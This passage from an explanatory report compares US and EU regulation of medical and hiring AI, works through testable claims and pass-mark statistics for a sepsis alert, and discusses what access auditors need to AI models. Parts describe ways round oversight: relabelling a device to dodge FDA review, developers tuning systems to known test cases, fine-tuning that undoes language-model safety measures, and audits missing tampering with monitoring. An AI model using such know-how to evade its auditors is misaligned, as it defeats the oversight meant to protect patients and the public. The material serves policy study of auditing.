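The table classifies the sepsis alert and three other imagined products. The EU column shows the position once the new dates have passed.

| Product | US device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert for ward staff | Device | High-risk, as a medical device |
| Tool that moves urgent X-rays up a radiologist's list | Device | High-risk, as a medical device |
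| Symptom chatbot for the public | Device if it gives medical recommendations, but the FDA may not enforce | High-risk if its maker intends a medical purpose and device law requires an outside assessment |
| CV-screening tool | Not covered | High-risk, as a listed use |

The sepsis alert is the easiest case in the United States. The FDA's list of devices includes software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and sends an alert to a health professional. Even so, hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model from the records company Epic that the FDA had never cleared. In the EU the alert is high-risk because device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

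In the United States, the X-ray tool is a device because it analyses an image, regardless of how much time the radiologist has to check its work. A program that reads the radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis for the report can qualify for enforcement discretion, but not if it analyses the image itself. This distinction is partly reasonable, because a doctor can check a summary against a page of text more easily than a machine's reading of a scan. But a wrong diagnosis in the report is just as bad for the patient in either case. In the EU, the X-ray tool might be in both groups if a hospital used it for emergency triage, which is on the list of uses. It would then follow the assessment procedure for devices, though the earlier starting date might apply.

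The chatbot's status is the least certain of the four, although its users are the least able to spot a mistake. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. Other FDA policies spare some low-risk software for patients, but it is unclear whether they cover symptom checkers. Covington notes that drafts of the 2022 guidance offered enforcement discretion for some of these tools, but that the FDA dropped the offer in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026. In the EU, the chatbot's status depends on whether its maker intends it to diagnose or only to provide general health information, a difference that a user with chest pain may not notice.

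The two systems differ most clearly on the CV-screening tool. American device law does not cover hiring, and no federal law requires such a tool to be approved before sale, though discrimination law applies to employers who use it. In the EU the tool is high-risk, although its own developer carries out the assessment. According to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes it. In American medical regulation, by contrast, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation is one of the factors that can exempt software from regulation altogether.

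US and EU rules also differ within medicine. Under the FDA's discretion, a company could now sell the long-range heart risk score in the US without an outside check. In the EU, the score would probably still be a medical device, and so would need an assessment before it could be sold.

### Escaping by rewording

Suppose the company behind the sepsis alert wants to avoid FDA review. It removes the message to the nurse and instead shows a number in the patient's record, in red if it is above the old threshold. It renames the product an "infection risk score", says that doctors should consider the score on their daily ward round, and lists the measurements behind each result. The model is the same and makes the same mistakes.

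The company now has an arguable case for selling without clearance. Vital signs that nurses take a few times a day may not count as a pattern. A single risk score can qualify for enforcement discretion, and the new statement of intended use mentions no urgent decision. The FDA's March briefing would also help the company, because the official said there that software is not a device merely because it is used in acute care or on hospital patients, and that some alerts may be exempt.

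Sepsis can kill within hours, so a doctor who sees a red number has to act at once, whatever the company wrote about ward rounds. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* also warns developers that marketing claims and the way a product works can bring it back under FDA oversight, so a brochure promising "early warning of sepsis" would undo the effect of the careful label. The FDA would probably win if it took up the case. But a company that decides its software is exempt does not have to apply for anything or ask the FDA for a ruling, so the agency might hear of the product only after a complaint.

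Some rewording is honest. If the company actually replaces an alarm with a score and an explanation, it changes how staff will use the software, and it may have good clinical reasons to do so. Checking whether the new label is honest requires comparing it with what happens on the ward.

The EU has two partial defences. Whether AI inside a product counts as a safety component depends first on the developer's intended purpose, but in 2026 the EU added that it also counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. This helps less with software sold on its own, because EU device law also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. The second defence applies to the listed uses. A developer may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database, and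 authorities can demand to see the document. A developer can't use this exception for a tool that scores individual job applicants, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

The United States could set up a similar register for decision support software at little cost. Each company that relied on the exemption would publish a page describing what its software does and why it qualifies. The FDA could search the entries for products that look like sepsis alerts under another name, though the register would not prove that any of the software works.

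### Tools that are never sold, and tools already on sale

An audit required before sale does not cover systems that organisations build for their own use. A large hospital, for example, can have its own data scientists build a sepsis alert from its records and use it without any sale taking place. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants these tools regulated, but not in the same way as commercial devices, and that three experts it interviewed agreed.

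A limited outside review makes sense for the hospital's alert. The alert has to work only on that hospital's patients, which removes one of the main worries about commercial software, and the cost of a full application might stop the project. But the people who built the tool may also decide whether it is good enough. An outside reviewer could check the test on local patients without demanding evidence from anywhere else. The software would need the full audit if the hospital later gave it to others. The AI Act avoids part of the problem because it covers systems put into service as well as those sold.

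Starting dates also leave a gap, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union's 2026 regulation makes clear that one unit on the market is enough to exempt a design. If a company sells a single copy of its CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The rule spares companies from redoing finished products, but it also gives them a reason to rush a sale before the deadline and then put off improvements that would count as significant changes.

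### Catching too much

Requiring audits of too many systems also does harm. Auditors who understand both medicine and machine learning are scarce, and auditing scheduling software leaves them less time for sepsis alerts. EU legislators acknowledged in 2026 that the Act's original definition of a safety component risked covering AI that posed little danger. They excluded AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, provided that its failure would not endanger anyone. Software that schedules appointments for a scanner should therefore not be high-risk merely because the scanner is a medical device.

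Over-broad rules can also make products worse. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports a common complaint that the FDA's 2022 rule on lists of options forced developers to add artificial choices even where clinical guidelines recommended a single treatment. A company whose software had correctly identified the one suitable antibiotic could avoid review by adding a less suitable one to the screen. The new enforcement discretion removes that incentive, which is the best argument for it. The FDA could have removed the incentive at less risk by limiting the discretion to recommendations taken directly from an established guideline, where a doctor can look up the answer, and continuing to review risk scores that a company's own model produces.

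## Setting the claim and the pass mark

An auditor needs a claim specific enough to be proved false, written down before anyone runs the test. If a company promises that its software "helps hospitals catch sepsis earlier", no test could disprove it, because the promise doesn't specify which patients it covers, how much earlier the software catches their sepsis, or what "earlier" is compared with.

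### From a promise to a claim

For the sepsis alert, a testable claim could have these seven parts:

| Part | The sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults on wards where about 7% of patients develop sepsis |
| Setting | General hospital wards, not intensive care or maternity |
| User | Ward nurses, who call a doctor if they are worried |
| Output | A message when the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold, which counts as correct only in the 24 hours before sepsis begins |
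| Comparator | Current practice: when staff without the alert first ordered treatment |
| Reference standard | The majority verdict of three intensive-care doctors who read the record without seeing the alert's output |
| Acceptance criterion | The whole 95% confidence interval is above 85% for sensitivity and above 88% for specificity, and more than half of the correct alerts come before staff ordered treatment |

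The reference standard is the method used to determine which patients had the condition. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the test result that allows for chance. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true figure. Requiring the whole interval to clear the pass mark makes it hard for a system to pass a small test by luck.

The choice of reference standard can greatly change the result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of software for diabetic eye disease, describes a Dutch study of a product called IDx-DR. Three specialists graded the same patients' photographs by two sets of criteria. The software's sensitivity was 91% by one set and 68% by the other. A developer who could pick the criteria after seeing both results could raise the reported sensitivity by 23 points.

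The timing of the output also matters. The summary that the FDA (2026) published when it cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device contains a real claim with most of these parts. The population is adults from their arrival in the emergency department to the end of their stay, and the output is a "Sepsis Risk High" flag in the patient's record. But the study counted a flag as correct if it appeared within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. A flag that appeared ten hours after onset could therefore count as correct, even though staff might already have started treatment.

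American rules already require some of this for sepsis software. When the FDA created the device category for this software in April 2024, it required developers to keep test data separate from training data. It also required them to give clinical reasons for their reference standard and performance goals, but did not say what the goals should be.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alert

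The share of alerts that are correct, or positive predictive value, depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line counts the true alerts, and the bottom line adds the false ones. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the results for 1,000 patients are:

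| Prevalence | Alerts | Correct alerts | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116 | 18 | 16% |
| 7% | 156 | 63 | 40% |
| 20% | 260 | 180 | 69% |

When a condition is rare, specificity has to be very high for most alerts to be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, a system with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 93% on the 7% ward and about 98% on the 2% ward. The pass marks in the sepsis claim, 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity, come from the same formula. If a product only just met them, about one in three of its alerts would be correct at 7% prevalence. Whether nurses would tolerate that many false alerts is a clinical judgment, and the company should have to defend that judgment before the test.

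In the Bayesian Health study, about 3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. The device produced 1,895 flags, of which 221 (11.7%) were correct. The formula gives about 19%, which roughly matches the study's result when counted per hospital stay. The per-flag figure is lower because one patient can set off several flags. It is the better guide to nurses' workload because they have to respond to flags. A claim should specify whether its figure is per flag or per hospital stay.

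### How many patients the test needs

A sensitivity measured on a sample will differ somewhat from the true one. If the true sensitivity is p and the sample contains n patients with sepsis, the standard error, or typical size of that difference, is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points either way, set 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

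n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

Only patients with sepsis count towards the 139. At 7% prevalence the company needs about 1,990 patients to find that many, and at 2% it needs nearly 7,000. Its original 1,000 records contained 70 cases, which gives a margin of error of 7 points, so its claim of 90% was compatible with anything from 83% to 97%. Each patient group that the auditor wants to examine separately also needs enough cases.

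Even 139 cases are too few for the pass mark in the table. If the product's true sensitivity is exactly the 90% its maker claims, the estimate will still come out below 90% about half the time. The lower end of the interval will then fall below 85%, and the product will fail. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the company has to replace 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the requirement to 283 cases, or about 4,040 patients.

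A small company may prefer to lower the mark. If the mark were 80% instead of 85%, the alert would need 70 cases to have the same 80% chance of passing. This is legitimate if the company states it openly, but hospitals would then be buying a product that might miss nearly one case in five.

### Harms too rare to measure

Suppose a fault occasionally makes the alert use another patient's blood results. If the chance of this is p for each patient, the chance of seeing no mix-ups among n independent patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The rule of three therefore states that after n independent trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

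If the company tests 4,040 patients and finds no mix-ups, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,350. A hospital group with 100,000 ward patients a year might then have 74 mix-ups annually. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients with no mix-ups. The rule also assumes that failures are independent. A bad software update could affect every patient on the same night, in which case thousands of patients would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

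Self-driving cars are the best-known example of this problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

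A realistic fleet will have some deaths, so testing would take much longer. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if the rate were close to that of human drivers. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

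Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the shortest of these distances, but it did so by running a taxi service. The company reports over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, which would fall just short of the 275 million even if no one had died. The national death rate is also a doubtful benchmark for these cars, because they travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

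Events more common than deaths give clearer results. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo itself reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 95%. A sensible pass mark before sale would therefore cover crashes and injuries and leave deaths to later monitoring. This assumes that cars with few minor crashes also have few fatal ones, which is plausible but needs checking as the cars drive more miles.

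### The IDx-DR trial

The 2017 trial of IDx-DR is a useful example because its organisers fixed the claim in detail beforehand. The software examines photographs of the retina to determine whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy, a form of damage that can lead to blindness, and no doctor has to check the images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took a second set covering more than twice as much of the retina, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's output.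 The software's maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software in advance and kept the results from the company until the end.

The plan required the trial to rule out a minimum level for each measure, and also set a higher target:

| | Level to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

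The software passed, but that result depended on how the criterion was worded. The table shows an estimated sensitivity above the 85% target, with an interval that extends below 82%. IDx-DR would therefore have failed the criterion proposed above for the sepsis alert, which requires the whole interval to be above 85%.

The analysis covered 819 of the 900 participants. Eight did not complete the procedures, 40 had no finished grading from the reading centre, and the software rejected the photographs of another 33 as too poor. Almost half of the 73 people in the last two groups had a cloudy lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of those in the analysis. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the minimum. That calculation leaves out the 33 with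 poor photographs, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the main result from 87% to 83%.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the clinic trial mainly to the stricter reference standard, the less experienced photographers and a less selective choice of patients. If the FDA had accepted a pass mark of 95% on stored images, the software would have passed, and clinics would have expected a higher sensitivity than it achieved in practice. Instead, the agency based its authorisation of IDx-DR partly on the clinic trial. IDx-DR was the first AI system authorised in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

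Later studies broadly support the claim that the software misses little serious disease, but it often gives no result and raises many false alarms. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, two specialists agreed with all 795 of the software's "no disease" results, but it rejected the images of 209 of the 1,350 patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports that the software found 141 of the 142 patients who needed referral, but flagged 332 patients in total.

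The least favourable results come from a German diabetes hospital, where Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested IDx-DR on 875 inpatients (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*). The software produced a result for only 63.4% of them. Among these patients, it agreed exactly with an eye specialist's examination in 54.2% of cases, rated the disease as more severe in 41.0% and as less severe in 4.8%. It still detected 94.4% of severe disease.

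This was a harder test than the American trial. The German staff could not use eye drops to widen the pupils or retake a rejected picture, whereas nearly a quarter of the American participants had needed the drops. The software also had to choose among four grades of disease instead of two. Some of its apparent overrating may have been correct, since specialists miss disease during examinations. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the software also overrated severity in 43.6% of patients compared with specialists' grades of the same photographs. The American pass mark applied to a clinic that could retake pictures and widen pupils, so a hospital that does neither is using the product outside the conditions of the claim.

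### What to compare the system with

Whether 87% sensitivity is good depends on what patients would otherwise get. In the usual American route to market, a new device is compared with an earlier one, called the predicate. A product about as good as its predicate can pass even if the predicate was poor. The two products may also have different uses. The predicate for the Bayesian Health device was the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which is for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, while the new device monitors every adult in the hospital. The FDA accepted the two as equivalent, but a false alarm rate that is tolerable in the first group could produce more alarms than staff can handle in the second.

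The pass mark could instead be the average clinician's performance. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same grading scale as the trial. Software that missed half of all cases would have beaten two of those three groups. This pass mark also would not protect patients whose own doctor is better than average if the clinic replaces that doctor with the software.

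Requiring the system to match the best clinicians avoids these problems but can keep useful products off the market. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 cases found by the Wisconsin reading centre, which was close to the best available. Yet most patients never get care close to that standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should.

Comparing software with current practice takes into account the patients who are never examined. Suppose 100 people have retinopathy, half are examined, and the examination finds 73% of cases. Current practice then finds about 37. Software with a sensitivity of only 60% would find 48 if it reached 80 of the 100. This is a good argument for selling the software where patients have no access to a specialist, but not for replacing specialists elsewhere. A developer could also exploit this comparison by testing its product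 in badly run hospitals.

Current practice improves over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a self-driving car that was safer than human drivers at the start of a long test might not be by the end.

For the sepsis alert, the best choice is probably current practice combined with a fixed minimum, so the claim above includes both. Beating the staff's own timing shows that the alert adds something, and the minimum prevents a weak product from looking good just because a hospital's staff perform poorly. Software that writes free text is harder to compare with anything because many answers may be acceptable.

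### How pass marks go wrong

A developer who sets the mark after seeing the data can nearly always find one that the product meets. Suppose a sepsis alert has a true sensitivity of 80%, and the company tests it at ten hospitals with 70 sepsis cases each. The chance that at least one hospital will show 87% or more is roughly 60%. If the company then presents that hospital's result as the whole test and sets the mark at 85%, its application will wrongly conclude that the alert meets the mark, even though every number in it is accurate.

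Setting the pass mark early helps only if missing it has consequences. Bayesian Health's criterion required the whole 95% confidence interval to be above 80% for the measures corresponding to sensitivity and specificity. The device caught 185 of 233 cases, or 79.4%, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%, but it needed to catch about 198. The FDA cleared it anyway, based on the "totality" of its performance, including the performance of individual flags.

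This decision has some justification, because the device has a harder task than its predicate and 80% was the company's own figure, not a known boundary between safe and unsafe. But the summary gives no pass mark for individual flags, so there was no agreed standard for judging that part of the evidence. If regulators are going to make exceptions, they should at least say in advance which secondary results could excuse a failure on the main one. Setting the main criterion in advance still helped here, since any hospital can read that the device missed it.

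Other pass marks are set on a number that is only loosely related to the benefit. For the sepsis alert, one such number is overall accuracy, the share of patients the system classifies correctly. On a ward where 7% of patients have sepsis, the alert would score 90%, while software that never sent an alert would score 93%.

The Sepsis ImmunoScore was tested with a better but still indirect measure. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the pass mark was an area under the curve above 0.75, and the software scored 0.81 in a study of 746 patients. This measure is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It suits a product that sorts patients into four risk groups, but a ward manager can't tell from it how many patients with sepsis the software will miss at a given threshold,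 or how many false alarms to expect.

Sometimes no one sets a common pass mark. The two sepsis products are in the same FDA category and had to meet the same requirement for clinically justified goals, yet one had to reach 0.75 on a ranking measure and the other 80% on two error rates. A hospital choosing between them can't tell from these results which is better. A single minimum for all sepsis software would be hard to justify, because the products are for different patients. The FDA could more easily require every developer in the category to report sensitivity, specificity and the share of alerts that were correct, all at the same few levels of prevalence, alongside its own pass mark for each.

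## Requiring developers to build in access and controls for auditors

Suppose the company behind the sepsis alert ran its trial in November, retrained the model in January and applies for an audit in March. The auditor wants to know why the software missed seven patients in the trial. But the company kept no copy of the November model and no record of the scores it gave, so it couldn't answer even if it cooperated fully. A law that only requires developers to submit to an audit would not prevent this. Some researchers and legislators therefore also want developers to keep records from the start and build test connections and version controls into the product.

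### What the auditor would ask for

For the sepsis alert, the auditor's requests might look like this:

| Request | What stays unknown if the company refuses |
|---|---|
| A test interface that reports the version number | Whether the claimed accuracy holds for patients the company did not choose |
| The risk score behind each alert | Whether missed patients were just below the threshold or nowhere near it |
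| Logs from the trial | Whether late or misplaced data caused any of the errors |
| Records of the training data | Whether test patients also helped to train the model |
| Design documents and earlier test results | Why the company chose its threshold, and whether it left out a bad trial |
| Interviews with staff | Whether staff followed the written procedures |
| The model's weights | Exactly how much each measurement counts |
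| Permission to retrain a copy | Whether the model gets worse when a hospital adapts it to its own patients |
| Controls to freeze, roll back and switch off a version | Whether a hospital could return to the audited version after a bad update |

The auditor sends a patient's measurements through the test interface and gets back whatever a nurse would see. Each answer should carry the model's version number, because otherwise the company could change the model between the test and the first sale without anyone noticing. Brundage and colleagues add that the company should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then train the next version to pass them.

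An auditor who sees only the alert's messages cannot tell the seven missed patients apart. With the scores, the auditor might find that five of them were just below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch those five but cause more false alarms. If their scores were close to zero, the model does not detect that kind of sepsis, and moving the threshold won't help much. The auditor can also use the scores to check whether the risk estimates are accurate. Of 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20%, about 20 should develop sepsis.

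Logs record what the system did with real patients. A useful entry would include the time, the software version, the measurements as the software received them, the score and whether the software sent a message. An auditor could then see if a blood result reached the software two hours late, which a test on tidy stored records would not reveal. Hourly scores for 1,000 patients over five days make 120,000 entries, too many to read. But if something went wrong in 1% of them, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the faulty entries. The auditor has to draw the sample, and the company must not be able to edit the log beforehand.

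*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that auditors can use a developer's internal test results to aim their own tests at whatever the developer left out and to see how the developer responded to bad results. Interviews are useful because they can reveal what staff actually did, while documents describe what staff were supposed to do. For example, in a trial of a sepsis alert, one of the doctors who decided which patients had sepsis may remember seeing the alert's output before deciding, which the protocol forbade.

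A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of new examples, which changes its weights. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures of large language models. An auditor should therefore be able to fine-tune any model that customers can. For the sepsis alert, this access matters only if the company lets hospitals retrain it.

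Hospitals need the version controls as much as auditors do. Freezing a version keeps the model unchanged while the auditor tests it. Rolling back restores an earlier version, and the auditor should test this too, since an old version may fail if the record system has since changed. The auditor should also switch the alert off on a test ward and check what the nurses see. If the messages simply stop, staff may assume that no patient is at risk.

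### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues distinguish these kinds of access:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs.
- **Grey-box access:** the auditor also sees some of the inner workings, such as the probabilities behind an answer.
- **White-box access:** the auditor sees everything inside the model, including the weights, and can fine-tune it.
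- **Outside-the-box access:** the auditor gets information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system, such as code, documents, training data and internal test results.

An auditor can have outside-the-box access without seeing the weights, or the weights without any documents.

Their paper draws on earlier research to argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because there can be too many possible inputs to test. If the sepsis alert uses twelve measurements and each can take ten values, there are a trillion combinations, and an auditor testing 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. An auditor can therefore use queries to prove that a fault exists, but usually can't use them to rule out faults.

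Looking inside a model can sometimes give auditors stronger evidence than testing its outputs. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that may slant its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor with black-box access could only collect examples of even-handed answers, while white-box access would let the auditor check whether the user's politics can be worked out from the model's internal state. If they can't, the model is much less likely to be slanting its answers that way.

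Black-box tests can also give misleading results. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a query exposes a fault, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the fault is in the model or in a filter around it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works on models of any design, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves in practice, provided the auditor queries the same version, with the same settings, that customers will get. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

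How much deeper access helps auditors probably depends on the product. Casper and colleagues reviewed existing research, much of it on image and language models. They show that deeper access makes more kinds of test possible, but they did not compare how many faults auditors find in the same product with more and less access.

For the sepsis alert, white-box access may add very little. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, a simple and common way of estimating risk. The risk p then depends on the measurements x₁ to x₁₂ as follows:

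log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

The model consists entirely of thirteen weights, b₀ to b₁₂. An auditor who gets exact scores for thirteen well-chosen imaginary patients can therefore solve thirteen equations to find every weight, without trying a trillion combinations. This method fails for a large neural network, and an auditor who saw only the messages would need many more queries. For a product like this, the documents and data records are more useful to an auditor than the inside of the model, because even the full set of weights would not show where the training data came from or which trials the company left out.

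### What an auditor may conclude

The amount of access limits what an auditor can honestly say afterwards. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | These tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
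| 2, moderate | Months; some view of the model's internals, samples of logs, interviews across the company | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company has trained no large model in secret | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
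| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it would cheat if it could | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, run from $300,000–600,000 for a first-level audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

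A review by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, illustrates the first level. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR made what it called a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. It could query the model for ten business days and see its reasoning. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. That may be enough to notice a surprising ability, but it gives little protection against a company that reports its scores selectively.

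The sepsis alert needs something like a second-level audit. The most likely problems are careless records and selective reporting of favorable results, and Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at that level to detect both. The audit should also be much quicker than one of a frontier developer, because there is only one product and perhaps twenty people to interview.

### What the law requires

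The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Before sale, they must also prepare technical documentation covering the system's design, training data and test results, and they must keep it for ten years.

The Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it does not specify that the logs must include every input and output. A company might argue that a list of the alerts it sent is enough, although an auditor also needs records of the patients who weren't flagged to find the missed cases. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can stop it, but it doesn't explicitly require developers to keep old versions working for auditors.

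Authorities that supervise the market can demand full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. They can get the source code only if checks based on the data and documents have not settled whether the system complies, and they need the code to decide. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before sale, can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. Starting with the documents and data suits the sepsis alert, since they are likely to answer most of the auditor's questions.

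The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and keep it confidential.

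The Illinois clause does not mention weights, fine-tuning or interviews. Auditors check compliance with the Act's rules, which mostly concern the developer's own safety framework, so a developer could argue that an auditor doesn't need the weights. The clause also does not name anyone to decide what is reasonably necessary when the developer and auditor disagree. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation for these disputes. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. For example, if the sepsis company withheld its earlier test results, the auditor would not assume that they were good.

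### Secrets, theft, privacy and cost

Developers worry that auditors will leak what they see. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for checking a simple product's accuracy, but an auditor can learn from the code how the developer prepared the data, which performance tests alone may not reveal.

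One reply is that auditors can see secrets without taking them away. They can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. They can also work remotely with what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis on the developer's servers but not copy the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they acknowledge that a company may find it harder to make outsiders follow its security rules.

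Anyone who can get thirteen exact scores from the logistic regression above can copy it even if its weights are hidden, so the company should limit who uses the test interface and record their queries. Casper and colleagues note that for larger models too, some kinds of internal information would let an outsider reconstruct weights that the developer never shared. They consider designing a flexible, thorough and secure interface an unsolved research problem.

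Attackers may also target the auditor. In March 2026 they stole a key from METR and used it to run up charges on publicly available models. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near misses. Such attacks are a good reason to leave valuable weights on the developer's own machines. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public bodies take a direct part in grey- and white-box tests of advanced AI, partly because the information is so sensitive.

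For the sepsis alert, patient privacy is a more serious objection than the theft of thirteen weights. The alert's logs and training data are medical records, and removing the names may not be enough, since a rare illness and a date of admission can identify someone. Casper and colleagues describe an approach that would help, in which the auditor writes the analysis and tests it on mock data, the developer runs it on the real data, and the auditor receives only the results. But an auditor who never sees a record can't tell whether the doctors labelled it correctly, so somebody independent still has to read a sample under the hospital's confidentiality rules.

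Small companies can fairly object to the cost. Even $300,000, the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' range, would be only $3,000 per customer for a company that sells to 100 hospitals, but a new company has to find the money before it has any customers. An audit of one simple product should cost much less. Keeping records is also cheap if the company plans for it, since 120,000 log entries would fit easily on a phone. Adding logging to finished software or reconstructing what happened in an old trial is much more expensive. A regulator could reduce the cost further by publishing a standard log format and test interface for each category of device.

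A developer can also file sensitive evidence confidentially with a regulator and publish a shorter version. The AI Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. The Illinois law gives officials less access. The developer may redact even the copy of the auditor's report that they request, although another clause implies that they may sometimes hold a full copy. The developer must describe and justify its redactions where it can do so safely.

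### METR's assessment of Anthropic

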